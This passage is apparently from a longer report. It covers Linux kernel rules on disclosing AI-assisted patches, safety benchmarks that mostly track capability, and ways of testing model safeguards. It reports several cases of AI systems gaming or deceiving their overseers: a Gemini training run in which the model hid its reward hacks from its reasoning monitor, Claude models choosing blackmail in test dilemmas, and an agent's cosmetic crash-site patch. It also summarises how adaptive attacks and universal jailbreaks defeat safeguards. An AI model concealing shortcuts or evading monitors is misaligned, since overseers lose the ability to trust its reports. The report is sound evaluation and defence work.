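In July 2026, Corbet counted 706 commits with the tag in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5 percent of the total. By October the share had risen to about 10 percent of the 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). The increase could come from better compliance or more use of AI. Nobody knows how many untagged patches involved AI, though developers believe its use is much more widespread than the number of tags indicates.

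Suppose that AI actually helped with 40 percent of patches, that 10 percent carry the tag, and that every tag is accurate. The chance that AI helped with a patch that has no tag is then:

P(AI | no tag) = (0.40 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.33

The missing tag lowers the reviewer's estimate only from 40 percent to 33 percent. The 40 percent is an assumption, but a missing tag will barely change any starting estimate when most people leave the tag out.

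The debate had reopened in July, when Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, proposed shortening the line to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). Reviewers would still know from the shorter line to take extra care. A later version of the patch describes the model names as free advertising that adds little or no useful information. According to the note above it, at least one maintainer was already deleting the tags before applying patches.

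Some developers cared more about how contributors had used AI. One suggested adding a comment to the tag, ranging from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". In reply, Brauner (2026) suggested dropping the kernel-wide rule and letting the maintainers of each part of the kernel set their own. In an exchange with Stoakes (2026), Vlastimil Babka noted that no rule could be enforced, since people can deny having used AI.

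Hellwig (2026) came closest to asking for evidence, writing that when a contributor has changed code with a tool such as Coccinelle, the useful disclosure is the script itself, which people already put in the commit log. A reviewer can rerun a script and compare the result with the patch. Gilbert's original proposal also recommended including the AI prompt where possible, but a prompt is much weaker evidence than a script because a model may write something different the next time.

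In October, Levin proposed removing the tag requirement because many contributors didn't know about it and others left the tag out on purpose. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer who had supported the tag, now backed its removal. Laurent Pinchart argued that clear expectations are still necessary even if some people ignore them. Torvalds was more concerned with people who wanted to restrict AI tools. He sarcastically suggested banning compilers too, and replied that developers should understand what they are doing whatever tools they use.

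The Linux kernel maintainers agreed to drop the AI tag requirement. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reported that the change seemed certain to go ahead, though it was not yet in the kernel on October 16. According to a report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, the maintainers still want contributors to disclose how they made a patch, but in the cover letter instead of the permanent record. A developer also pointed out in the thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* that a separate kernel document on generated content still calls for disclosure.

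LPAR objects that when serious defects appear, nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI-generated code caused them. That is a loss, since tracing bad patches was one of the tag's main purposes, but the tag was already unreliable for this. If AI helped with 40 percent of patches and only 10 percent carried the tag, a search for the tag would miss three-quarters of the AI-assisted patches.

The kernel's developers have meanwhile put more effort into checking patches. Posch reports that they run several AI models on each patch, with a budget for Meta's models, and compare the results to filter out false findings. These checks have an advantage over tags because they don't depend on the submitter's honesty. An AI reviewer can still miss that a change is only cosmetic, so its approval doesn't prove that the patch works.

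### Bans, approvals and closed doors

Some projects have stricter rules. QEMU, a program that emulates computers, essentially bans AI-generated contributions. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned them in 2024 over copyright, quality and ethics concerns, and NetBSD, an operating system, requires its core developers to approve them in writing.

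Part of the Linux kernel also bans AI-generated patches. On August 3, 2026, Kroah-Hartman announced that he would reject them in drivers/staging, a directory for drivers that aren't yet good enough for the main kernel. LINUX.ORG.RU's *В drivers/staging ядра Linux перестанут принимать созданные LLM патчи* (2026) explains that maintainers deliberately leave simple tasks there for beginners to learn from. An AI tool could finish those tasks correctly and still defeat their purpose. The ban exempts confirmed fixes for real vulnerabilities, because repairing those matters more than giving beginners practice.

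Other projects restrict who can submit. GitHub now lets a project accept pull requests only from its collaborators, or turn them off. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) reports that Ghostty, a terminal program, is moving to invitation-only contributions and requires a discussion before anyone sends code. GitHub calls such measures a rational response to an imbalance in which the contributor gets the credit while the maintainer is left with the upkeep.

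The table compares these rules with the kernel's guidelines for researchers, which Kees Cook quoted in the debate over Gilbert's proposal. The guidelines predate the AI policy and require details of any testing and analysis tools.

| Rule | What it mainly controls | Evidence that the patch works |
|---|---|---|
| Linux, Assisted-by | What wrote the patch | Not required |
| Linux, Signed-off-by | Who answers for the patch | Not required |
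| QEMU and Gentoo, bans | What wrote the patch | Not required |
| NetBSD, written approval | What wrote the patch and who allows it | Left to the core developers |
| Linux, drivers/staging | What wrote the patch | Needed only for the vulnerability exception |
| Ghostty, invitations | Who may submit | Not required |
| Linux, guidelines for researchers | How the author found and tested the change | Details of testing required |

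These projects ask for tests and review in other ways, so "not required" in the table applies only to the rule in that row. A contributor can still follow most of the rules and submit a cosmetic patch. A handwritten guard at the crash site would be acceptable under a ban on AI, and a trusted insider could write one too.

No project appears to have published figures on how a ban or limit changed the quality of its submissions, or on how many good patches it kept out. The nearest evidence is that some of the flagged pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' study broke a project's AI policy. So a policy doesn't stop everyone from submitting, but it gives maintainers a quick and consistent reason to close a request.

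How much a ban hurts a project depends on how many good patches it excludes. In SwiftTerm, most pull requests now involve AI and the fixes are usually roughly right, so an effective ban would shut out a lot of useful work. A ban makes more sense in drivers/staging, where the maintainers want people to learn and could use automated tools themselves if they only wanted the cleanup done.

Projects can also tell submitters what counts as a vulnerability before they send anything. Trail of Bits found that AI models rate almost everything as critical unless they are given a project's threat model (a description of the attacks it should withstand) and severity criteria. The firm says the security documentation of PyCA, a group of Python cryptography projects, was "dramatically effective" at reducing false positives, but gives no figure. The firm recommends adding a file named AGENTS.md that points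 AI agents to such documents. Unlike a disclosure tag, which only labels a report, this file helps submitters produce a better one, but only if their tools read it.

### Two programs that check before they send

Someone can also check a finding before it reaches the maintainer. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub tried this in a pilot called Codename MDASH. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that the pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects.

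商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports that a Microsoft model called MAI Cyber scanned the code and GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates. Seven researchers from another Microsoft team then checked by hand that each problem was real and worked out a specific fix, spending about two days on each project. They contacted the maintainers of AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty only after this.

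By November 15, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws, but only 14 of the fixes were in official releases, so users of the released software were still waiting for the other 41. The remaining 44 reports may still be correct, since maintainers may not have reached them yet. These counts measure how many reports maintainers acted on more than how many flaws are gone, because they don't show whether anyone tested the fixes against variants of the original attacks.

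Filtering reports saves maintainers time. An ImageMagick maintainer said that it used to take 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report before starting on a fix, and that the checked reports were much more efficient to handle. At 30 minutes each, even 2,000 raw findings would take 1,000 hours to read, while 99 reports would take about 50. A Netty maintainer said that the bottleneck is now maintainers' limited time for repairs, rather than finding flaws.

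Microsoft announced a new version of its security model at the same time, so the pilot also served as publicity for a product. The pilot had no comparison group that received unchecked reports. The selected projects already had support from a GitHub fund, so the results may be harder to repeat with volunteers who have less help.

Patch the Planet, a project of OpenAI and Trail of Bits, usually sends patches as well as reports. In its first week, Trail of Bits' engineers used OpenAI's models to make 64 pull requests to 19 projects, and maintainers merged 37 of them (58 percent). The engineers also filed 51 public issues, and maintainers had already closed 19 of those with a fix. Some other reports went through private channels and aren't in these totals.

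The merge rate doesn't measure how often security repairs succeeded, because many of the pull requests did something else. Some added tests or automatic scanning, and one made a confirmation message clearer for administrators of PyPI, the main index of Python packages. Trail of Bits says that its best contributions were arguably not bug fixes. Merged patches can also be wrong, as the dispute over two of the project's patches and the firm's count of regressions showed.

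A credible report can be enough, without a ready-made patch, for maintainers who know their code and have time. After Trail of Bits privately reported a group of problems in aiohttp, a Python library for web clients and servers, its maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. One problem concerned limits on resource use that looked like protection but took effect only after the library had stored an attacker's data, too late to prevent the damage.

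By late August, the project had grown to 70 codebases, and Trail of Bits' *Issues found* listed 2,036 potential bugs. Maintainers had merged fixes for 466 of them, or 23 percent, and fixes for another 213 were still open. The other 1,357 had no fix listed. The 2,036 include reports that were closed during triage, so the total doesn't show how many bugs were real. The 466 merged fixes far outnumber the 126 merged pull requests that Trail of Bits reported in September, probably because the 466 include fixes that maintainers wrote themselves.

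### A patch description with evidence

Most contributors don't have seven researchers to check their work, but they can still report what they tested. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) recommends automated tests and human review before merging any AI-written patch. It also recommends a separate step to confirm each finding, and a regression test for every flaw that developers fix, so that the flaw can't return unnoticed.

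The example below combines that advice with the kernel's tags and its guidelines for researchers. The flaw in mruby and the developers' repair are real, but the people, tests and results are fictional.

A rule requiring such a description could have exposed the AI agent's guard. With only the guard in place, the tests below for assignment to an array and for an array as first argument would fail. The author would have had to leave out those tests, report that they failed or lie about them.

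People can invent test results, as someone did with the fake debugger session sent to curl, so the description comes with a script that the maintainer can run on both versions. Writing this takes time, so a strict rule makes sense for security patches but is excessive for a spelling correction.

```text
ILLUSTRATION: NOT A REAL SUBMISSION

Title: Pack 13 arguments when keyword arguments follow

In the flaw CVE-2022-1276, mruby reads memory out of bounds when a program assigns to part of a string with 13 positional arguments and a keyword argument.

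The root cause is that gen_assignment compares the argument count with 14. The keyword arguments and the new text need two more slots, so 13 positional arguments already fill 15. The compiler leaves them in separate registers, but the virtual machine expects an array.

CHANGE
The compiler now packs the arguments at 13. This gives every
function that reads arguments the array it expects.

EVIDENCE (run verify.sh to repeat these tests on both versions)
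Original PoC:             old crashes; new does not
Assignment to an array:   old crashes; new does not
Array as first argument:  old uses wrong arguments;
                          new uses the right ones
12 positional arguments:  same output from both
Fuzzing near the PoC:     no crash in the new version in 20 minutes
Existing project tests:   all pass
New regression test:      old fails; new passes

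SIMILAR CODE
I checked the compiler's other uses of this limit and found no
other wrong comparison.

LIMITS
Saved bytecode from an older compiler keeps the flaw until someone
compiles the program again. I did not test 32-bit systems.

TOOLS AND REVIEW
An AI agent drafted the change. I reviewed every line and ran the
tests. Sam Example repeated them on another computer.

Assisted-by: ExampleAgent:example-model-1
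Tested-by: Sam Example
Signed-off-by: Jo Example
```

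## When does a better safety score not mean a safer model?

A maintainer can run the same script on a program before and after a patch. Isolating one change to an AI model is harder because companies usually change many things between releases. Outsiders therefore often judge a model's safety by its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. A safety score can rise because the model has become safer, but also because it has become more capable in general, or because training changed the behavior the test measures without much changing the risk.

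### Where the word came from

Scholl (2022) proposed the term "safetywashing" in a post of the same name on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. The term comes from greenwashing, in which companies misleadingly present themselves as friendly to the environment. Scholl's example of greenwashing was the oil company Chevron, which spends little on a two-acre butterfly preserve in California and many millions on advertisements about it. The example of safetywashing was a company that wanted to train models to use every software interface in the world and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence".

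Scholl did not assume that everyone who does this is lying. Hotel signs that ask guests to reuse towels probably help the environment a little, and some of the people who put them up sincerely care about it. The word is older than the post. One commenter remembered hearing it often in 2018 among people who worked on AI ethics, mostly on Twitter.

A commenter on *beware safety washing*, a similar post on another forum, pointed out a weakness in the comparison with greenwashing. Anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions, but people disagree about the right approach to AI safety, so it is hard to show that a company is doing it wrong. They also disagree about what counts as safety. The post described using "safe" to mean "unbiased" as safetywashing, while the commenter thought preventing bias now was relevant to preventing worse harm later.

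In a comment on Scholl's post, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, recommended a questionnaire in which researchers explain how their work reduces the risk of catastrophe. Another commenter feared this would encourage safetywashing, because researchers can think of some unusual case in which almost any AI paper would help. Two years later, Hendrycks and others tried to settle such arguments with data.

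### A capability score and its correlations

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked how much of a model's safety score one could predict from its general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differed most:

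Capability score of model *i* = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

B is the table of rescaled scores, with one row per model, and PC₁ is the list of weights. The capability score, a single number for each model, captured 70.8 percent of the variation among the chat models. The researchers then used Spearman's correlation to compare the models' order on the capability score with their order on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant safer. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

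The table below shows the method with five models. All the models and scores are invented.

| Invented model | Knowledge test | Math test | Capability score | Truthfulness test | Jailbreak test | Privacy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −2.1 | 30 | 60 | 90.1 |
| B | 50 | 40 | −0.5 | 45 | 80 | 90.2 |
| C | 60 | 30 | −0.4 | 40 | 50 | 90.3 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 1.2 | 55 | 70 | 90.4 |
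| E | 80 | 60 | 1.7 | 70 | 55 | 90.5 |
| **Correlation with capability** | | | | **0.9** | **−0.3** | **1.0** |

With only two capability tests that rise together, both get the same weight, so the capability score is the sum of the two rescaled scores divided by √2. If no two models tie, Spearman's correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. On the truthfulness test, only B and C swap ranks, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. On the jailbreak test, which measures resistance to prompts written to make a model break its rules, Σd² is 26 and the correlation is −0.3.

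A company that replaced model C with model E could announce that truthfulness had risen from 40 to 70 without doing any safety work. More capable models nearly always do better on this test.

About half of the real benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of about 0.82 between math scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams.

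| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 0.29 |
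| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists the jailbreak prompts | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

More capable models were more sycophantic and contained more knowledge about biological weapons, so a company that reported only truthfulness and ethics scores could show progress while these other risks grew.

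A benchmark's name was a poor guide to its correlation with general capabilities. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions whose context doesn't reveal the answer and another whose context does. The ambiguous set had a correlation of −0.37 and the clear set 0.77. BBQ includes the clear set only for contrast, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind used it as a safety measure for its Gemma models. That may have been an honest mistake, since both sets share the name of a well-known bias test.

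Sometimes the formula behind a score explains the correlation. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it states 70 percent confidence. A common measure, the Brier score, averages two terms over the confidence levels, and lower is better:

Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

Here *c* is the stated confidence and *p* is the share of those answers that are right. Only the first term concerns calibration. Suppose one model is right 60 percent of the time and always states 60 percent, while another is right 95 percent of the time and always states 85 percent. The first is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. The second is miscalibrated but scores 0.01 + 0.0475, or about 0.06, a much better score, since lower is better. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure based on the first term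 alone.

Ren and colleagues had little reason to favor particular benchmarks, since some of the team had helped write both ETHICS, which did badly by their standard, and MACHIAVELLI, which did well. But their sample was only 26 models. At that size, a measured correlation of 0.40 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.68, so a benchmark near their cutoff could belong on either side. TruthfulQA's correlation is clearly high, with an interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.92. Many of the models also came from the same families, so the real uncertainty is larger than these intervals show.

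### Objections to the correlation

A safety property can be important even if it improves with capability. Chatbot users benefit from more truthful answers whether the improvement came from safety research or from a larger model. Ren and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that if a problem will shrink as models grow, safety researchers should work on problems that won't. That advice is sensible, but it assumes that the benchmark measures the property well. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary by adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), concedes that a benchmark may correlate with capability because it measures the safety property badly. In that case, the score would improve as models grow, but the problem might not shrink.

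nostalgebraist, a commenter on that summary, asked why one diagram in the study mentioned the slope of the line between capability and safety, which the methods section never explained. The slope matters because a correlation doesn't show how far the scores are apart. In the invented table, the privacy test has a perfect correlation with capability, but the best and worst models differ by only 0.4 points. No company would advertise that gain, and a safety technique that added five points would stand out at once. adamk, one of the study's authors, agreed that the spread of scores across models was a more natural way to put this and that the paper should probably have said so.

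Another commenter, shash42, objected that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety work, so the two could rise together without one causing the other. If companies started removing knowledge about weapons from their best models, WMDP would begin to correlate positively with capability, and the improvement would be real. Someone could also make a benchmark look independent of capability by choosing which models to include. adamk accepted that the correlations don't show causes and may not last, and suggested comparing models that had similar training. The study still gives outsiders good reason to ask for more evidence when a company cites a score that correlates highly with capability, but the correlation alone can't show that the company is safetywashing.

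The models in the study are also old. The strongest were from early 2024 and far weaker than current ones. According to the summary, TruthfulQA correlated less with capability among weaker models, and sycophancy's correlation with capability may change in the same way.

Two studies from 2026 partly support the result and add reasons for caution. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines benchmarks for AI agents, which act through software tools. In an exploratory analysis, scores on R-Judge and InjecAgent tended to rise with capability, while scores on AgentHarm, a test of harmful agent tasks, did not. One capability measure was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions earlier used in research on supervising advanced AI. Ren and colleagues had argued that GPQA was really a capability test, citing its correlation of 0.78 with capability.

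The same study shows how small samples can mislead. R-Judge and AgentHarm seemed to involve a trade-off among seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation among 18 models was 0.02. Leaving out one company's models also changed part of the exploratory analysis, and the researchers declined to conclude that a single "safety" factor exists.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that two safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "refusal" or "bias", often rank models differently. Their correlation is frequently close to zero or negative, whereas capability benchmarks that share a label usually rank models in a similar order. The researchers don't regard this as proof of bad design, because "bias" may cover several separate things. Still, a company's model could improve on one refusal benchmark while getting worse on another, and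 the company could truthfully report only the improvement.

### The Gemini 4 Argon penalty

A safety score can rise even though the risk hasn't fallen, either because the model has become more capable in general or because training has changed the evidence that the test relies on.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehavior such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly, as GenProg did with its empty list. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

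*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

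Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26 percent rise. The shortcuts it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The problem would have grown and become harder to see, but someone who counted hacking terms would have thought it had shrunk by more than half.

Google compared this with a similar run after it had hidden the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably made the model mention its hacks less. The evidence is thin because it comes from one comparison and one small run that was not part of any production model. It is credible partly because Google published an embarrassing result about its own training. Dragan and Popa use it to explain why Google does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

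The penalty was worse than an ordinary cosmetic change, such as a guard at a crash site, because it damaged the written reasoning that reviewers use to find misbehavior. The guard leaves the program's code open to inspection. Some models may be especially good at keeping things out of their written reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, had more control over its reasoning than any current model on a test called CoTControl. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test didn't exist yet.

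### What *Teaching Claude Why* found

Anthropic found that training a model on cases similar to those in a safety test could improve its score without making it much safer in other situations. The test places a model in fictional dilemmas where it can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, chose blackmail in up to 96 percent of trials.

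Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model. The obvious approach was to train the model on answers in which it behaved well, using thousands of dilemmas written to resemble those in the test. The table gives the average rate of misbehavior on the test afterward. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Tokens (millions) | Misbehavior on the test (%) |
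|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas | about 30 | 15 |
| The same, with answers that also discuss ethics | about 30 | about 3 |
| More of these answers | about 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

The last two rows have the same score, but the models had learned different things. In the advice data, a person faces the dilemma and the model only helps them think it through, so the examples are very different from the test. The model trained on advice had the best overall result on a broader automated assessment that covered other kinds of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas like the test lowered misbehavior on the test but not on separate audits.

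This effect depended largely on the last step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, training on advice about the same subject left the rate of misbehavior at 19 percent, almost as high as with no extra training.

The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories targeted the test's dilemmas, but training on the largest set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The benefit lasted through later training.

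Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on dilemmas like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never chose blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test, so nobody could tell from the scores which models were trained on similar dilemmas.

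Kutasov and colleagues compare training on the test to fixing a symptom, which closely resembles the agent's patch for mruby. Both stopped the known failure and left the cause in place. The researchers add that such training is risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They still think it makes sense for a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak, where the test covers nearly all of the risk.

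Anthropic designed the training, the test and the separate assessment, so these results need confirmation from outside the company. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. A model might also learn to recognize when it is being tested for safety, which would improve its results on many safety tests at once. The researchers acknowledge that their audits can't rule out situations where Claude would do something catastrophic on its own.

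### What to ask about a score

A reviewer should first ask what else would have raised the score. When a benchmark's scores rise with capability, the best comparison is the same model with and without the safety measure. If that isn't possible, the reviewer can compare models of similar capability. Suppose a company announces a model that scores 65 on the truthfulness test in the invented table. If it is as capable as model D, it scored ten points higher than D, and capability doesn't explain the difference. If it is as capable as model E, it scored five points lower than E, so the score doesn't show a safety improvement.

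Ren and colleagues recommend that creators of safety benchmarks publish how strongly scores correlate with capability. They doubt rules about fair comparison are enough, because researchers have ignored such rules before. In early work on image recognition, for example, some measures of robustness corrected for general accuracy, but later researchers returned to measures that didn't. A benchmark whose formula leaves out capability, like the calibration measure, is harder to misuse.

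Reviewers should also check explanations other than capability. In the Argon run, the count of hacking terms could have been lower because the model hacked less or because it didn't mention its hacks. The solutions showed which it was, so when what a model writes about its behavior improves, a reviewer should ask for a measure of the behavior itself.

Reviewers can also ask whether the gain appears on a test the developers did not train for. New questions in the same format are a weak check, because a model trained on blackmail dilemmas may do well on new ones. The audits at Anthropic were more informative because they covered different situations.

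A test kept separate from training also becomes less reliable as developers use it to choose between methods. If they try 20 training methods and keep the one with the best result, that result is partly luck, even if no model trained on the test. Kutasov and colleagues used the blackmail test this way when they compared versions of their data, so the broader assessment is better evidence that the advice training works than the 1 percent in the table. A company can help reviewers by stating which tests resembled its training data, which it used to choose between methods, and which it ran only once, at the end.

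## What evidence shows that a model safeguard works?

Many safeguards are easier to test than a whole model because the developer can switch them off. For example, a company can send the same dangerous requests to a model with and without an output filter.

To test a safeguard fairly, the developer should first state which threat it is meant to stop, since a filter that stops a curious teenager may not stop a chemist who can work on it for a month. Determined attackers will try to find out how the safeguard works, so testers should know this too and have enough time to use it. The developer also has to count the harmless requests that the safeguard refuses, because a filter that blocked everything would pass any test of security.

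### Safe, or just unable to help?

The table uses invented models, filters and numbers to show why the result without the safeguard matters. In this example, testers put 1,000 dangerous requests to each model and counted the answers that would have helped an attacker.

| Invented system | Dangerous answers without the filter | Dangerous answers with the filter | Share the filter stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
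| Small model, filter 1 | 40 | 30 | 25% |
| Large model, filter 1 | 800 | 600 | 25% |
| Large model, filter 2 | 800 | 30 | 96% |

The last column is 1 minus the second number divided by the first. If companies published only the results with the filter, the first and third systems would look equally safe. The small model is fairly safe, but mainly because it usually lacks the information to answer. If a company credited filter 1 with this result and put the same filter on its large model, 600 dangerous answers would get through.

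A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. A developer can argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, or that safeguards contain an ability it has. A small model that lacks the ability supports only the first argument, which no longer applies when a more capable model replaces it.

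In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the safety organization FAR.AI urged companies to publish results from before and after they add safeguards. They argue that the earlier results show how much harm could follow if someone bypassed the safeguards or stole the model. They found that OpenAI had published both kinds of result for its o1 model. Anthropic had tested the abilities of "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3.5 but had not reported how well its safeguards worked. For Gemini 1.5, Google had reported only results with safeguards in place. DeepSeek had published no safety evaluation of R1.

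Bowen and colleagues also tried the comparison themselves. They didn't have access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they estimated ability from the chemistry questions in WMDP, which are harmless enough not to set off safety filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o and o1 both got 70 to 75 percent of the knowledge questions right, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15 percent, but it got only 45 percent of the knowledge questions right, so its refusals were blocking less ability.

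The researchers judged the models against cutoffs of 60 percent for knowledge and 20 percent for compliance, which they describe as arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55 percent on knowledge, so it would have counted as dangerously knowledgeable with a cutoff of 50 percent. The knowledge test is also a weak substitute for testing an unguarded model, so the researchers want government institutes to have access to one.

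### Why fixed tests flatter a defense

Developers often test a safeguard on a fixed list of jailbreak prompts that worked on earlier models. This test has the same weakness as replaying one proof of concept against a code patch. The developer can adjust the defense until every prompt on the list fails, but an attacker sees the finished defense and looks for whatever it misses. In an adaptive test, the testers study the defense before designing their attempts against it.

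A high average can also be misleading. Suppose that a filter stops 99 percent of attempts and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a safeguard blocks 99 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is more than 99 percent. Real attempts aren't independent. Testers learn from each refusal, which improves their chances, but a filter that stops one idea might also stop 500 variations of it. A developer should therefore report how much effort it took to get past the safeguard, as well as the share of attempts that failed.

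*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) broke 12 published defenses by designing attacks for each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. The researchers, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could fail, not how much trouble it would give an ordinary criminal.

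The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how many hours of expert work it takes to defeat a safeguard. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says the institute found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most dangerous requests in a field, for every system it had tested. But these jailbreaks were getting harder to find. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat one system and more than 7 hours to defeat another released six months later. Experts usually needed much less time for requests outside biology.

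The institute found almost no relationship between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097), so resistance doesn't seem to rise with capability as scores on many safety benchmarks do. It attributes the differences in resistance mostly to how much effort companies put into their defenses.

Testers continued to get past safeguards in 2026. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a team at the AI Security Institute got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. In February, the institute had also announced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search, hours of expert work will become a less reliable measure of how difficult an attack is.

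### What the institute and the industry recommend

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps, in which developers state what the safeguards must prevent, describe the safeguards, collect evidence that they are sufficient, plan regular reassessments, and justify their conclusion in writing. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, described its members' practices in a report from its series *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. Members first test whether a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, they add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

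| | AI Security Institute | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | The developer writes down what the safeguards must prevent, ideally naming the attackers | Developers model the threat, typically with experts in the field |
| **Tests** | Attacks by testers, fixed test sets and automated attacks can all supply evidence | Developers test safeguards separately and in combination |
| **Outsiders** | Third parties gather the evidence or assess it | Developers may use outside firms, researchers or bounties |
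| **After release** | The developer reassesses the safeguards regularly | Developers may track how well the safeguards hold up |
| **Decision** | The developer writes a justification, shares it for criticism and may publish a redacted version | Developers judge the remaining risk, and some document their argument |

Neither document is binding. The institute recommends a procedure, whereas the Forum mostly describes what developers do or might do, so a company could skip several of the practices and still fit the description. The institute's first step, writing down the goal, is especially useful against security theater because the developer can't easily switch to a more convenient goal after seeing the results.

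The Forum reports that many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have, sometimes including the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. It also warns that internal teams may have blind spots and that a model can become too cautious and refuse legitimate medical questions. It says some developers have begun to estimate the remaining risk by comparing it with the risk from a model without safeguards.

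*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written partly by researchers at the institute, shows how such an estimate might work. Testers record how long it takes them to get each dangerous request answered. The developer adds this time to the time the whole harmful project would take, then estimates how many people would persist that long and succeed.

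Here is a simplified example with invented numbers, in which everyone who persists succeeds. Out of 100 people who start a harmful project, 20 would work on it for 10 weeks, 5 for 20 weeks and 2 for 30 weeks. The project takes 30 weeks without AI and 10 weeks with an unguarded model. If safeguards add 10 weeks, the number of additional successes caused by the model is:

Without safeguards: 20 − 2 = 18
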